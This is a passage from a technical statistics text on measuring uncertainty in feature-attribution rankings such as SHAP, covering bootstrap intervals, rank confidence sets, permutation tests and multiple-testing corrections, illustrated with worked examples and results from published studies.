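Multiplying by $P$ subtracts the average of the 24 entries from each one, which removes any error that shifts every estimate equally. The same formula works for attribution scores or gaps with shared draws if baselines replace label assignments and the covariance of the baseline averages replaces $\hat\Sigma$.

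Depending on the dataset, 79.2% to 99.7% of the variance between references remained after the noise was subtracted, so the choice of labels had a real effect on the estimated benefit. On a blood donation dataset, for example, the benefit was positive for all 24 assignments but ranged from 0.09 to 0.25, on an accuracy scale where chance is 0.5.

A change of sign here corresponds to two features swapping places in an attribution ranking, and the evidence for such changes was much weaker. Four datasets had both positive and negative estimates, but only Jungle had intervals clearly on both sides of zero. Its lowest estimate was −0.020 (95% interval −0.031 to −0.008) and its highest was 0.083 (0.069 to 0.096).

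## Bootstrap intervals for gaps and ranks

The bootstrap uses a single run to estimate how much scores would differ between runs. A run consists of many random draws, such as feature orders. The analyst samples the same number of orders from the recorded list with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, then recalculates the scores. The spread of the scores over a thousand or more of these resamples approximates the spread between real runs. This takes almost no computing time because the model outputs are already saved.

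### What to resample

The bootstrap should resample whatever the software drew independently, together with everything computed from it. For permutation sampling, each resampled unit is a whole feature order with the output changes of all the features. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque, 2018) used this scheme for Shapley values that divide the variance of a simulation's output among its inputs.

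Resampling each feature's changes separately would lose the correlation between features. In the earlier example $f=x_1+3x_2x_3$, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, every order gives 3 to one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ and 0 to the other. The gap between them is 3 or −3 in each order, and its standard error with 10 orders is 0.95. Separate resampling would underestimate this standard error at about 0.67.

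Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the Bootstrap to Quantify the Authority of an Empirical Ranking*, recommend separate resampling for some rankings, such as those of 6,319 genes measured in 30 samples, where they assume that the estimates for the leading genes are nearly independent. Attribution scores with a fixed total are rarely close to independent when there are only a few features, so resampling whole orders is safer.

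If the software draws five new background rows for each order, the bootstrap should resample each order and its rows together as a block. A plain average over orders doesn't need the bootstrap, because its standard error has a simple formula. The bootstrap is more useful for other kinds of estimator.

KernelSHAP is one of these. Each resample of its coalitions needs a new regression. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, evaluates coalitions in batches and stops when the standard deviations from this bootstrap are small enough. When it explains several inputs at once, it applies the criterion to the median input, so nearly half of the inputs may still have larger errors than the criterion allows. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) compared three ways of estimating KernelSHAP's variances and covariances. The bootstrap and a least-squares formula agreed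 closely, while a method that groups the samples gave erratic results.

With Covert and Lee's paired sampling, the bootstrap unit is a coalition together with its complement. For $x_1+3x_2x_3$, any sample with at least two different pairs gives the exact scores. Resampling single coalitions would break up the pairs and show sampling error that the estimator does not have.

Small budgets cause a different problem, because a resample can contain too few distinct pairs to fit the regression. With 15 features and 20 pairs, a typical resample contains 13 distinct pairs, and the regression needs 14. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (König, Stern and Tol, 2022) bootstrapped a ranking of economics journals and had a similar problem. It dropped four journals that cited the others so rarely that some resamples had no solution.

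To measure the error from background rows, the analyst resamples the rows, averages the stored outputs again for each coalition, and solves for the scores. If the software evaluated every coalition, the analyst can just resample the scores for the individual rows, since their average is the final score.

A global ranking averages absolute scores over many inputs, so the unit to resample is a whole input with the scores of all its features. König and colleagues similarly resampled from 88,928 articles, keeping each article's full list of citing journals. An earlier method used only the citation totals between journals, so it missed the variation between articles in the same journal. That variation matters because the journal explains just 16% of the variation in citations. König and colleagues call their method a cluster bootstrap, though they drew articles separately within each journal.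 The term more often means drawing whole groups, which is the right choice when several inputs come from the same patient.

| Unit resampled | Error that the interval covers | Error that it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature orders, or coalition pairs with a refit | Choice of orders or coalitions | Background rows shared by all of them |
| Background rows | Choice of rows | Choice of orders or coalitions |
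| Whole inputs | Choice of inputs, and sampling noise that is independent between inputs | Background rows shared by all inputs |

Resampling rows and orders together covers both errors, but the interval is usually slightly too wide. None of these schemes covers integration error or the effect of retraining the model.

### An interval for a gap and for its change

For permutation sampling, the interval for the gap between features $i$ and $j$ takes four steps.

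1. Record the output changes of both features in each of the $n$ orders.
2. Draw $n$ orders with replacement and average each feature's changes over them.
3. Subtract the two averages, taking absolute values first if the ranking uses them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

When two baselines share draws, the analyst bootstraps the change in the gap by using the same resampled orders for both baselines and subtracting one baseline's gap from the other's in every resample. Without shared draws, the analyst resamples separately for each baseline. If the baselines are reference distributions with unrelated rows, the rows need separate resamples even when the orders are shared.

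Take $f=x_1+3x_2x_3$ again and compare the baselines $(0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,0.5)$. The gap is the score of $x_2$ minus the score of $x_1$. When $x_2$ switches after $x_3$, the gap is 2 under both baselines. When $x_2$ switches before $x_3$, the gap is −1 under $(0,0,0)$ and 0.5 under $(0,0,0.5)$. Suppose $x_2$ switches after $x_3$ in six of ten sampled orders.

| Quantity | Exact value | Estimate | 95% bootstrap interval |
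| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap, baseline (0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.10 to 1.70 |
| Gap, baseline (0, 0, 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.40 | 0.95 to 1.85 |
| Change, shared orders | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 to 1.05 |
| Change, separate orders | 0.75 | 0.60 | −0.45 to 1.65 |

(The last row assumes that $x_2$ switches after $x_3$ in six of the ten orders for each baseline.) With shared orders, the interval for the change in the gap excludes zero, which is good evidence that changing the baseline affected the gap. But the gap only widened, so $x_2$ ranks above $x_3$ under both baselines.

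Claiming that two features reversed order requires an interval for their gap that is entirely above zero under one baseline and entirely below zero under the other. For a pair chosen in advance, two ordinary 95% intervals are enough. If the true order is the same under both baselines, a false claim requires one of the intervals to lie entirely on the wrong side of zero, which happens at most 2.5% of the time for each interval and therefore at most 5% of the time in total.

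Ten orders are enough for an illustration but too few for a reliable interval. Bootstrapping a handful of run averages is also unreliable. In the earlier table of five shared seeds, the standard interval for the change was −0.055 to −0.005, but a bootstrap of the same five differences gives roughly −0.046 to −0.014, which is too narrow. Resampling the hundreds of orders inside each run avoids this problem.

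### Why the bootstrap fails for ranks

A simple way to get rank intervals is to rank the features in every resample and report the middle 95% of each feature's ranks. This works if the scores are far apart relative to their errors, but not if scores are tied or nearly tied.

Suppose features A and B have the same target value, so that each would come first in half of repeated runs. In any single run, chance puts A ahead by $z$ standard errors (behind if $z$ is negative), and the resamples are centred on that difference. A then comes first in a share $\Phi(z)$ of the resamples, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Since $z$ is itself standard normal, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A lead of two standard errors gives 98%, even though the right answer is 50%. A larger sample does not help, because the chance difference and the standard error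 shrink together.

Hall and Miller proved the general result and illustrated it with a simulation. They drew 1,000 observations of ten independent variables with a standard deviation of 1, five with a mean of 1 and five with a mean of 0. Each of the five variables with a mean of 1 should hold each of the top five ranks in 20% of resamples, but the ordinary bootstrap gave visibly uneven shares. They also worked out a case in which one of five tied variables is estimated one standard error too high and the other four are estimated exactly. Its bootstrap rank is biased, averaging 1.95 over the resamples instead of 3, and too stable, with a variance of 1.4 instead of 2.

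Their remedy is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws only $m$ of the $n$ observations in each resample. Smaller resamples are noisier, so a chance lead in the original data has less effect. For two tied features, the share of resamples in which one leads becomes $\Phi(z\sqrt{m/n})$. With $m=0.3n$, this share falls between 14% and 86% in 95% of experiments, compared with 2.5% to 97.5% for the ordinary bootstrap. In the simulation with five tied leaders, drawing 300 of the 1,000 observations gave shares closer to 20%.

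The extra noise also makes real differences harder to detect. If one feature leads another by three standard errors, the trailing feature comes first in about 0.1% of ordinary resamples but in 5% of resamples with $m=0.3n$. With the smaller resamples, a 95% rank interval therefore includes both places. Hall and Miller found the same effect in a ranking of 75 Australian schools by exam results. The ordinary intervals already averaged more than 14 places wide. Using 35.5% of each school's exams made them 58% wider, and the widest covered 81% of the possible ranks.

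The analyst also has to choose $m$. Hall and Miller offer a tuning method, but their theory requires every gap to be either clearly larger than the error in a sample of size $m$ or clearly smaller than the error in a sample of size $n$. The method has no guarantee for gaps between those sizes, which are common at the edge of a top-k set.

In *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018) measured how badly bootstrap intervals can fail when they must cover all the true ranks at once. They simulated 100 datasets for each setting, each with ten items whose estimates had a standard error of 1. The table shows how often all ten intervals contained the true ranks. The bootstrap column is for a published method that calibrates rank intervals to hold jointly, and the last column is for intervals based on pairwise differences.

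| Range of the true values | Bootstrap rank intervals | Pairwise differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.1 | 37% | 100% |
| 0 to 1 | 54% | 99% |
| 0 to 7 | 84% | 100% |
| 0 to 15 | 90% | 100% |

The target was 95%, and the bootstrap method missed it even when the items were spread over 15 standard errors.

### Bootstrapped overlap

Top-k overlap has the same weakness, because each resample contains the error of the original run plus the error from resampling. In the earlier credit example, savings ranked third in 16% of runs, but in 24% of resamples on average over many runs.

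The extra noise can produce a false baseline effect. Suppose two baselines have identical target values and the analyst has one independent run for each. The average top-3 overlap is about 0.92 between resamples of the same run, which share that run's error, but about 0.88 between resamples of different runs. Changing the baseline seems to lower the overlap, although the true figure is 0.91 both within and between baselines. Detecting a real baseline effect on overlap therefore requires a noise floor estimated from separate runs.

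### From gap intervals to possible ranks

A sounder method is to bootstrap the gaps, then work out the ranks. A gap is continuous, and its bootstrap distribution behaves well even when the true gap is zero. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses this approach for rankings built from pairwise votes. For attribution scores, the steps are as follows.

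1. Estimate the gap $\hat g_{ij}$ between every pair of features and its standard error $s_{ij}$.
2. In each resample, compute every gap $g^*_{ij}$ again and record the largest value of $|g^*_{ij}-\hat g_{ij}|/s_{ij}$ over all pairs.
3. Let $c$ be the 95th percentile of these largest values, and give each gap the interval $\hat g_{ij}\pm c\,s_{ij}$.
4. Count feature $j$ as surely ahead of feature $i$ if the interval for their gap lies entirely on $j$'s side of zero.
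5. Feature $i$'s best possible rank is 1 plus the number of features surely ahead of it. Its worst is $d$ minus the number surely behind it.

The intervals from step 3 contain all the true gaps at once in about 95% of experiments. Whenever they do, every "surely ahead" and every range of ranks is correct. Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data*, show that this argument also holds for ties, where the range includes all the ranks that the tied items could share. A feature is certain to be in the top k if its worst possible rank is k or better, and certain to be outside it if its best possible rank is worse than k.

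The bootstrap can fail for the absolute value of a feature's score when the score is close to zero, because the absolute value function has a kink there. This seldom matters for the top of a ranking, where the signs of the scores are usually clear.

The multiplier $c$ is smaller if the analyst needs fewer comparisons. *csranks* (2024), an R package, has separate procedures for one chosen item's rank, for all ranks at once and for the set of the best items. For global rankings, *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) runs paired t-tests between features over the explained inputs, adjusts them for multiple testing and converts the results into ranges of ranks.

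### A top-2 set under two baselines

The scores below are invented for a model that predicts an older patient's risk of hospital admission. One baseline is the average adult and the other is the average person over 60. Each absolute score has a standard error of 0.02 and the errors are independent, so each gap has a standard error of 0.028.

*Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (2023) compares two top-k sets by building a 97.5% confidence set for each, so that both are correct with 95% confidence. Here each baseline has six gaps. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate equally among the comparisons, raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.87. The interval for every gap is therefore plus or minus 0.08.

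| Feature | Score, average adult | Possible ranks | Score, average over-60 | Possible ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 0.50 | 1 | 0.22 | 3–4 |
| Glucose | 0.38 | 2 | 0.40 | 1–2 |
| Blood pressure | 0.27 | 3–4 | 0.29 | 2–4 |
| Weight | 0.22 | 3–4 | 0.36 | 1–3 |

Under the over-60 baseline, glucose surely ranks above blood pressure and age, and weight surely ranks above age. The other three gaps are smaller than 0.08.

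The estimated top two changed from age and glucose to glucose and weight. The intervals support the claims that age left the top two and that glucose stayed. They do not show that weight took age's place, because blood pressure could be second instead.

Blood pressure and weight also appear to swap places, with blood pressure ahead by 0.05 under one baseline and weight ahead by 0.07 under the other. Taken alone, this 0.12 change in their gap has a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.20, so it is very probably real. The reversal is unproven because neither lead exceeds 0.08.

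*Uncertainty in Ranking* (Rising, 2021) proposes measuring a ranking's uncertainty with a single number, the share of all possible rankings that the intervals allow. Four features can be ranked in 24 ways. The intervals allow two of these under the average-adult baseline and five under the over-60 baseline, so the ranking is less certain under the second even though the standard errors are the same.

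### The price of caution

With ordinary 95% intervals, a gap of 0.055 would have been enough, and weight's lead of 0.07 over blood pressure would have counted as clear. Protecting every comparison at once requires a larger gap, and the required gap grows with the number of features because $d$ features have $d(d-1)/2$ pairs. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) warns that correcting for all of them drastically reduces the power to detect real differences. With 30 features, there are 435 pairs and the Bonferroni multiplier is 3.86, so resolving the same gap takes almost four times as many samples as with the ordinary multiplier of 1.96. Step 3 above does somewhat better because it accounts for the correlations between gaps, and selective-inference tests do better still by checking only the ranks that the data suggest.

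The coverage of 99% to 100% in Al Mohamad and colleagues' simulations also shows that their intervals were wider than necessary. When they ranked 61 Dutch hospitals by deaths after surgery for abdominal aneurysms, nearly every hospital could have held nearly any rank. Such wide intervals may be warranted there, because the method could tell hospitals apart when they differed more. When it ranked them by the type of surgery used, it ruled out first place for 44 of the 61. A stepwise version of the method, which relaxes the threshold as it settles the clear cases, shortened only five intervals, each by one place.

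In König and colleagues' ranking, too, the more rigorous methods generally gave wider intervals than the simple bootstrap, particularly for journals in the middle. First place was still the only possible rank for the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, so the top rank can be certain even when the middle ranks are not.

Chandra and Xie (2025), in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*, try to reduce the width while keeping the coverage guarantee. Their method assumes that the analyst can simulate the noise in the data from a known distribution. It removes each simulated noise pattern separately from the observed data and records the resulting ranking. The confidence set consists of the rankings from noise patterns inside a region that contains the real noise with 95% probability. This gives at least 95% coverage at any sample size, whereas bootstrap coverage is approximate and relies on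 large samples.

They compared the two on ten jokes, with users choosing their favourite from groups of three. With 1,200 choices, their intervals contained 5.6 ranks on average and the bootstrap intervals 7.0. With 9,600 choices, the averages were 1.8 and 3.0. The methods differed more on the wealth of billionaires in five countries, where a bootstrap of the differences could not rule out any rank for any country. At the 75th percentile, their method gave first place as the only possible rank for Russia and second as the only one for India. The joke comparison is cleaner because the billionaire analysis also discarded simulated rankings that differed too much from the observed one, using a cutoff the researchers chose.

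Even these intervals can be wide. In a simulation with 16 groups and 100 observations in each, all the intervals contained the true ranks in 97.6% of datasets, but their average length was 9.4 places. The average was about 11 places for groups in the middle of the ranking and 7 for those at the ends.

The method is hard to apply to attributions. The software draws feature orders from a known distribution, but their effect on the scores depends on model outputs that the analyst has not computed. The analyst could treat the errors as normal with an estimated variance, but would then lose the exact guarantee. Chandra and Xie also assume that no two true values are equal, but features with identical roles, such as $x_2$ and $x_3$ in $x_1+3x_2x_3$, have equal scores.

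Bazylik and colleagues' exact method allows ties. They designed it for surveys in which each person picks one party, and it uses the known distribution of such counts. In Greater Melbourne, its interval for the Green Party's rank contained only 4, while the bootstrap interval ran from 3 to 7. In some other regions, the bootstrap intervals were slightly shorter.

Some attributions have the same structure as a survey. Suppose the explained output is a yes-or-no decision, "no" for the baseline and "yes" for the input, and switching a feature to its actual value never turns a "yes" back into a "no". Then exactly one feature in each random order changes the decision, and a feature's Shapley value is the probability that it is the one that does so. The orders correspond to voters and the features to parties, so the exact method applies without a normal approximation.

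## Permutation tests and randomized reference rankings

An analyst with several runs under each baseline can test for a baseline effect without a formula for the estimation error. If the baseline makes no difference, shuffling the baseline labels across runs should give results similar to those from the original labels.

### Shuffling the labels

The permutation test for two baselines takes four steps.

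1. Measure the distance between every pair of runs, for example one minus the Jaccard index of their top-3 sets.
2. Subtract the mean distance between runs with the same baseline from the mean distance between runs with different baselines.
3. Reassign the baseline labels in every possible way, keeping the number of runs per baseline, and repeat step 2 each time.
4. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the real one, that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

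Suppose an analyst runs the invented credit model five times under each baseline, and only third place varies. Under the zero baseline, credit history comes third in four runs and savings in one. Under the mean baseline, savings comes third in four runs and credit history in one. Two runs with different third features have a Jaccard distance of 0.5. Of the 25 pairs with different baselines, 17 disagree, which gives a mean distance of 0.34. Of the 20 pairs with the same baseline, eight disagree, which gives a mean of 0.20. The observed difference between the two means is 0.14.

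Of the 252 ways to give five of the ten runs the first label, 52 produce a difference of 0.14 or more. The p-value is 52/252, or 0.21, so these runs are weak evidence of a baseline effect, even though a different feature ranked third in most of them.

Top-3 sets don't record how large the gap was in each run. With the earlier gaps of 0.05 and −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05 per run, a test on the sets is significant at the 5% level in about half of experiments. A test that shuffles the labels and compares the average gaps is significant in roughly three quarters of them.

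The analyst has to shuffle whole runs. Ten runs produce 45 distances, but each run contributes to nine of them, so a t-test that treats the distances as independent observations would exaggerate the evidence. Ecologists use the same kind of test to compare the species found at different sites, and they likewise shuffle each site's complete species list as one unit, as PRIMER-e's software guide *Test by permutation* describes. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) instead applies a permutation test to two populations' votes between pairs of items. Those votes can be separate observations, whereas all the pairwise orders in an attribution run come from one set of scores.

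### What the shuffle assumes

The test assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats every permutation test as a test of exchangeability. Runs are exchangeable if they are independent and have the same distribution, so the assumption holds when the baseline has no effect on the estimates and each run uses fresh random draws.

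Reusing background rows can invalidate the permutation test. Suppose both baselines represent the same population, but the analyst draws 100 rows for each baseline and reuses them in all five of its runs. Runs with the same label then share a sampling error that differs from the one shared by runs with the other label. If the coalition noise is small, the test will detect the difference between the two samples of rows and indicate a baseline effect where none exists. Drawing new rows for every run solves this.

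The test is also useless for integrated gradients with evenly spaced steps, because reruns of that method are identical. Any difference between the baselines, even one due entirely to integration error, therefore gives the smallest possible p-value.

### Swapping within pairs

Shared draws also break exchangeability across the whole pool, because two runs with the same seed resemble each other more than two runs with different seeds. But if the baseline has no effect, the two runs that share a seed are still exchangeable, so the analyst swaps baseline labels only within each pair. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) shows that a permutation test remains valid when it uses a suitable subset of the permutations, such as these swaps.

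For a single number, such as the gap between two features, swapping a pair reverses the sign of its difference. In the earlier example with five shared seeds, switching from the zero baseline to the typical applicant changed credit history's lead over savings by −0.06, −0.02, −0.04, −0.01 and −0.02. There are 32 possible combinations of signs for these five differences. The average is this far from zero only when the signs are all negative, as observed, or all positive, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.06.

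Shuffling all ten gaps without regard to seed gives a p-value of 0.40. The shuffled groups contain different seeds, so the large variation between seeds, which cancels in the real comparison, remains in the shuffled ones. Ignoring seeds hides an effect here, but it would create false effects if the errors under the two baselines were negatively correlated, as in the earlier example where sharing feature orders doubled the variance.

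The sign test gives a p-value of 0.06, although the earlier 95% interval for the same data, −0.055 to −0.005, excludes zero. The two results can differ because the interval assumes normal errors, which the sign test does not, and because the sign test's p-value cannot fall below 0.06 with five pairs.

### The smallest possible p-value

The number of possible label assignments limits how small a permutation test's p-value can be. With equal groups, a two-sided test counts at least two assignments, the real one and the one that swaps the two baseline names, because both give the same distance.

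| Design | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 runs against 3 | 20 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 4 runs against 4 | 70 | 2/70 = 0.029 |
| 5 runs against 5 | 252 | 2/252 = 0.008 |
| 5 matched pairs | 32 | 2/32 = 0.063 |
| 6 matched pairs | 64 | 2/64 = 0.031 |
| 10 matched pairs | 1,024 | 2/1,024 = 0.002 |

A permutation test with three runs per baseline can never reach the 5% level, however large the effect. Five matched pairs are also too few, although pairing often makes the comparison much more precise. An analyst using shared draws needs at least six seeds for this test.

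A computer can go through 252 assignments instantly, but ten runs against ten have 184,756, and larger designs usually require a random sample of assignments. If $b$ of $m$ sampled assignments give a difference at least as large as the real one, the natural estimate of the p-value is $b/m$. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this estimate makes false positives too common. With 20 simulated results and a nominal level of 5%, the true rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. They recommend

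$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1},$$

which counts the real assignment along with the sampled ones and is never zero. It is slightly too cautious when the sample can contain repeats.

### Unequal noise

A small p-value is evidence against exchangeability, which can fail even if both baselines have the same true ranking. Suppose the true attribution of credit history exceeds that of savings by 0.05 under both baselines, but the standard deviation of the estimated gap is 0.01 under the first and 0.20 under the second. Savings almost never takes third place under the first baseline, but it does so in 40% of runs under the second. With 20 runs per baseline, savings would typically take third place in none of the first set and eight of the second, and the permutation test would give a p-value of 0.003. This result correctly indicates that the two sets of runs differ, but the change of baseline affected only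 the noise in the estimates.

Ecologists have studied this problem. *Some solutions to the multivariate Behrens–Fisher problem for dissimilarity-based analyses* (Anderson, Walsh and colleagues, 2017) discusses two popular permutation tests, ANOSIM and PERMANOVA. ANOSIM compares the ranks of distances between and within groups, much like the test above, and it can reject because the groups have different centres, different spreads or both. PERMANOVA compares the variation between group centres with the variation within groups, and unequal spread affects it little if the groups are the same size. If the sizes differ, PERMANOVA rejects too often when the smaller group has more spread and too rarely when the larger group does. In the simulations in *How does heterogeneity of multivariate dispersions affect ANOSIM, PERMANOVA, and the Mantel test?* (Anderson and Walsh, 2012), ANOSIM was also far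 more sensitive to unequal spread than PERMANOVA.

Giving each baseline the same number of runs is therefore sensible, but switching to PERMANOVA would not fix the problem in the credit example. Savings is in 40% of the estimated top-3 sets under the noisy baseline and almost none under the other, so the centres of the two groups differ. Noise changes the average top-3 set even when it does not change the average score.

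A test on the gap avoids this because the average gap is close to 0.05 under both baselines. Pairing the runs and flipping the signs of their differences works even with unequal noise, if the errors are symmetric around zero. The analyst can also draw more samples for the noisier baseline until the spreads are similar.

Another option is to test the spreads separately with a permutation test. PRIMER-e's *Concluding remarks* on PERMDISP, its version of this test, recommend reading the result alongside PERMANOVA's. If both tests are significant, the spreads differ, but the centres may or may not differ.

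### Chance overlap between unrelated rankings

Some studies compare overlap with what two random rankings would produce. This is a different null hypothesis, and a much easier one to reject.

Fix the top-k set from one ranking of $d$ features and draw the other set at random. Each of its $k$ features has a probability of $k/d$ of belonging to the first set, so the expected overlap is $k^2/d$ features. For $k=5$ and $d=20$, that is 1.25. The number of shared features $r$ follows the hypergeometric distribution,

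$$P(r)=\binom{k}{r}\binom{d-k}{k-r}\bigg/\binom{d}{k}.$$

| Features shared by two random top-5 sets of 20 | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 19.4% |
| 1 | 44.0% |
| 2 | 29.3% |
| 3 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 0.48% |
| 5 | 0.006% |

If two baselines' top-5 sets share four features, the overlap is therefore above chance, with a p-value of 0.005. This is good evidence that the rankings are related, as expected for one model and one input, but it does not show whether the fifth feature changed because of the baseline or because of noise. If reruns under one baseline always share all five features, an overlap of four would suggest a baseline effect, even though it is far above chance.

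Chance overlap is more useful for comparing results with different values of $k$ or $d$. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, rescales the overlap to

$$\frac{r-k^2/d}{k-k^2/d},$$

which averages zero for random sets and equals 1 for identical ones. In the credit model with five features, two random top-3 sets already share 1.8 features on average. The two baselines' overlap of two features, which looks respectable as 2/3, gives an index of only 0.17. Four shared features out of five, from a list of 20, give 0.73.

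*Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) makes a similar correction when judging whether attributions find known binding sites in DNA. The chance level varied 3.6-fold across 268 transcription factors, the proteins that bind to these sites, so the same raw recovery rate could exceed chance by much more for one protein than for another.

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) applied the hypergeometric null to language models. They scored attention heads, which are components that move information between words, by their effect on whether a model follows a false statement in its prompt. In one comparison, a Llama model and its instruction-tuned version shared eight of their top ten heads. The models have hundreds of heads, and the p-value for this overlap was $2\times10^{-15}$.

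That null suits the researchers' question, which is whether tuning preserves the important heads. They note that it does not test differences between model families. The tiny p-value is irrelevant to a claim that the other two heads changed. Supporting that claim would require knowing how often two of the top ten heads change when the scoring is repeated on the same model.

### Testing many features, inputs and baselines

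Twenty independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false positive 64% of the time when there are no real effects. A baseline study can involve far more than twenty tests, since it may test every feature for every input and every pair of baselines.

Holm's procedure limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. The analyst sorts the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/n$, the second with $0.05/(n-1)$, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and that test and all later ones count as not significant. The example below uses invented results for the scores of four features, with five runs in each of the two groups compared.

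| Feature | p-value | Threshold | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Savings | 2/252 = 0.008 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | significant |
| Credit history | 4/252 = 0.016 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | significant |
| Debt | 8/252 = 0.032 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | not significant, stop |
| Age | 10/252 = 0.040 | not used | not significant |

Age has a p-value below 0.05 but fails because Holm's procedure stopped at debt. A Bonferroni correction, which uses a threshold of 0.0125 for every test, would have kept only savings. Holm's procedure offers the same protection against false positives, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni for tests like these.

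With too few runs, no result can be significant after the correction. With five runs per baseline, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008, which is above Holm's first threshold once there are seven or more tests. Testing ten features requires six runs per baseline, and testing all 435 pairs of 30 features requires nine.

Errors in tiny p-values also matter more after a correction for multiple testing. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 random permutations each. With p-values computed as $b/m$, about 30 genes would have a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had an effect, and they would remain significant after any correction.

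If the claim is about inputs in general, the analyst doesn't need to test each one. Patel took the median of the three or five repeats for each of the 120 people and applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which flips signs as the paired test above does but uses the ranks of the differences. Patel then applied Holm's procedure across the conditions because it does not require independent tests, and these tests shared people and a reference condition.

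With 120 people, even a very small effect can be statistically significant. The smallest median change in KernelSHAP's age score was 0.0009, and its adjusted p-value was still below 0.001. Patel rightly distinguishes statistical significance from practical importance.

### The SHAP multiplicity study

Hwang and colleagues instead compared disagreement between runs against artificial random explanations. Their study is the most detailed measurement of rerun disagreement in SHAP so far. They used a model seed to control training and an explainer seed to control the choice of background rows. They varied each seed over five runs while fixing the other, which gave ten pairs of runs per input for each seed. They did not cross every model seed with every explainer seed, so they could not tell whether some trained models are noisier to explain than others.

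The study covered four datasets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, a simple neural network and FT-Transformer, a larger neural network for tabular data. The main experiments used 100 background rows, chosen at random, by K-means, by stratifying on the model's predictions, or by a compression method called CTE. KernelSHAP evaluated up to 1,024 coalitions, enough to cover every coalition of ten or fewer features. In the largest test, one run over the 9,000 test applicants took about 24 hours on a GPU.

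The table gives results for KernelSHAP with FT-Transformer and random rows. The percentages are shares of run pairs with the trained model fixed. The last column gives the source that generally caused more disagreement across model types.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Different top-3 set | Different leading feature | Larger source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 6% | model |
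| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4% | model |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported | explainer |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 43% | explainer |

Hwang and colleagues suggest that models trained on little data vary more, which would explain the pattern in the last column. This is plausible, but four datasets are too few to separate the effect of size from that of their other differences, and some model types were exceptions.

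Better sampling methods did not remove the disagreement. On Give Me Some Credit, the top-3 set changed in 10% to 65% of pairs across random rows, stratified rows and CTE, depending on the model. CTE reduced changes in FT-Transformer's leading feature from 43% to 32%. On the same dataset, rankings for confident predictions sometimes varied more than rankings for predictions near 50%.

On German Credit, disagreement above the reference level rose from 14% of pairs for the top two features to 46% for the top five, averaged over the four ways of choosing rows. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, the top-3 set changed in 78% to 84% of pairs.

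### How the reference levels work

For distances between score vectors, the study's reference is a Dirichlet model, which divides a fixed total $T$ at random among the features. A group of $r$ leading features receives a share $\rho$ on average, and a larger $\kappa$ keeps each draw closer to the average. The root-mean-square distance between two independent draws is

$$T\sqrt{\frac{2(1-c)}{\kappa+1}},$$

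where $c=\rho^2/r+(1-\rho)^2/(d-r)$ is the sum of the squares of the features' average shares.

Hwang and colleagues set $T=0.4$ and let about a third of the features lead. They varied $\rho$ from 0.6 to 0.8 and $\kappa$ from 5 to 15 to get a range of reference distances. They used the lowest distance as their threshold. For the ten features of the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the formula gives distances from 0.125 to 0.214.

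Almost no pair of runs exceeded the threshold on any dataset, but the threshold is very lenient. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations that used 100 random rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those that used the full training data. A rate of 0% therefore means that the runs agreed more closely than nearly random divisions of credit would, which is weak evidence of stability.

For rankings, the study uses a Mallows model, which gives each ranking a probability proportional to $q^s$, where $s$ is the number of feature pairs ordered differently than in a chosen central ranking. With three features and $q=0.4$, the central ranking has a weight of 1, the two rankings with one reversed pair have 0.4 each, the two with two reversed pairs have 0.16 each, and the complete reversal has 0.064. Dividing by the total of 2.184 gives the central ranking a probability of 46%.

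The study drew 20,000 pairs of rankings for each value of $q$ (0.3, 0.4 and 0.5) and again took the lowest mean distance as the threshold. These pairs are a more demanding reference than the hypergeometric null because both rankings in a pair vary around the same centre. On German Credit, the threshold for the top-3 Jaccard distance was 0.298.

Two top-3 sets that differ in one feature are 0.5 apart, so every change in the set exceeds that threshold. Pairs of rankings drawn from the Mallows model often exceed it too. With $q=0.3$, the formula implies that two such rankings have different top-3 sets about 57% of the time. The 49% for FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit is therefore below the reference model's rate, even though the study describes those pairs as exceeding the baseline. The finding is still worrying for anyone who relies on the top three features, because nearly half the pairs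 disagree on them.

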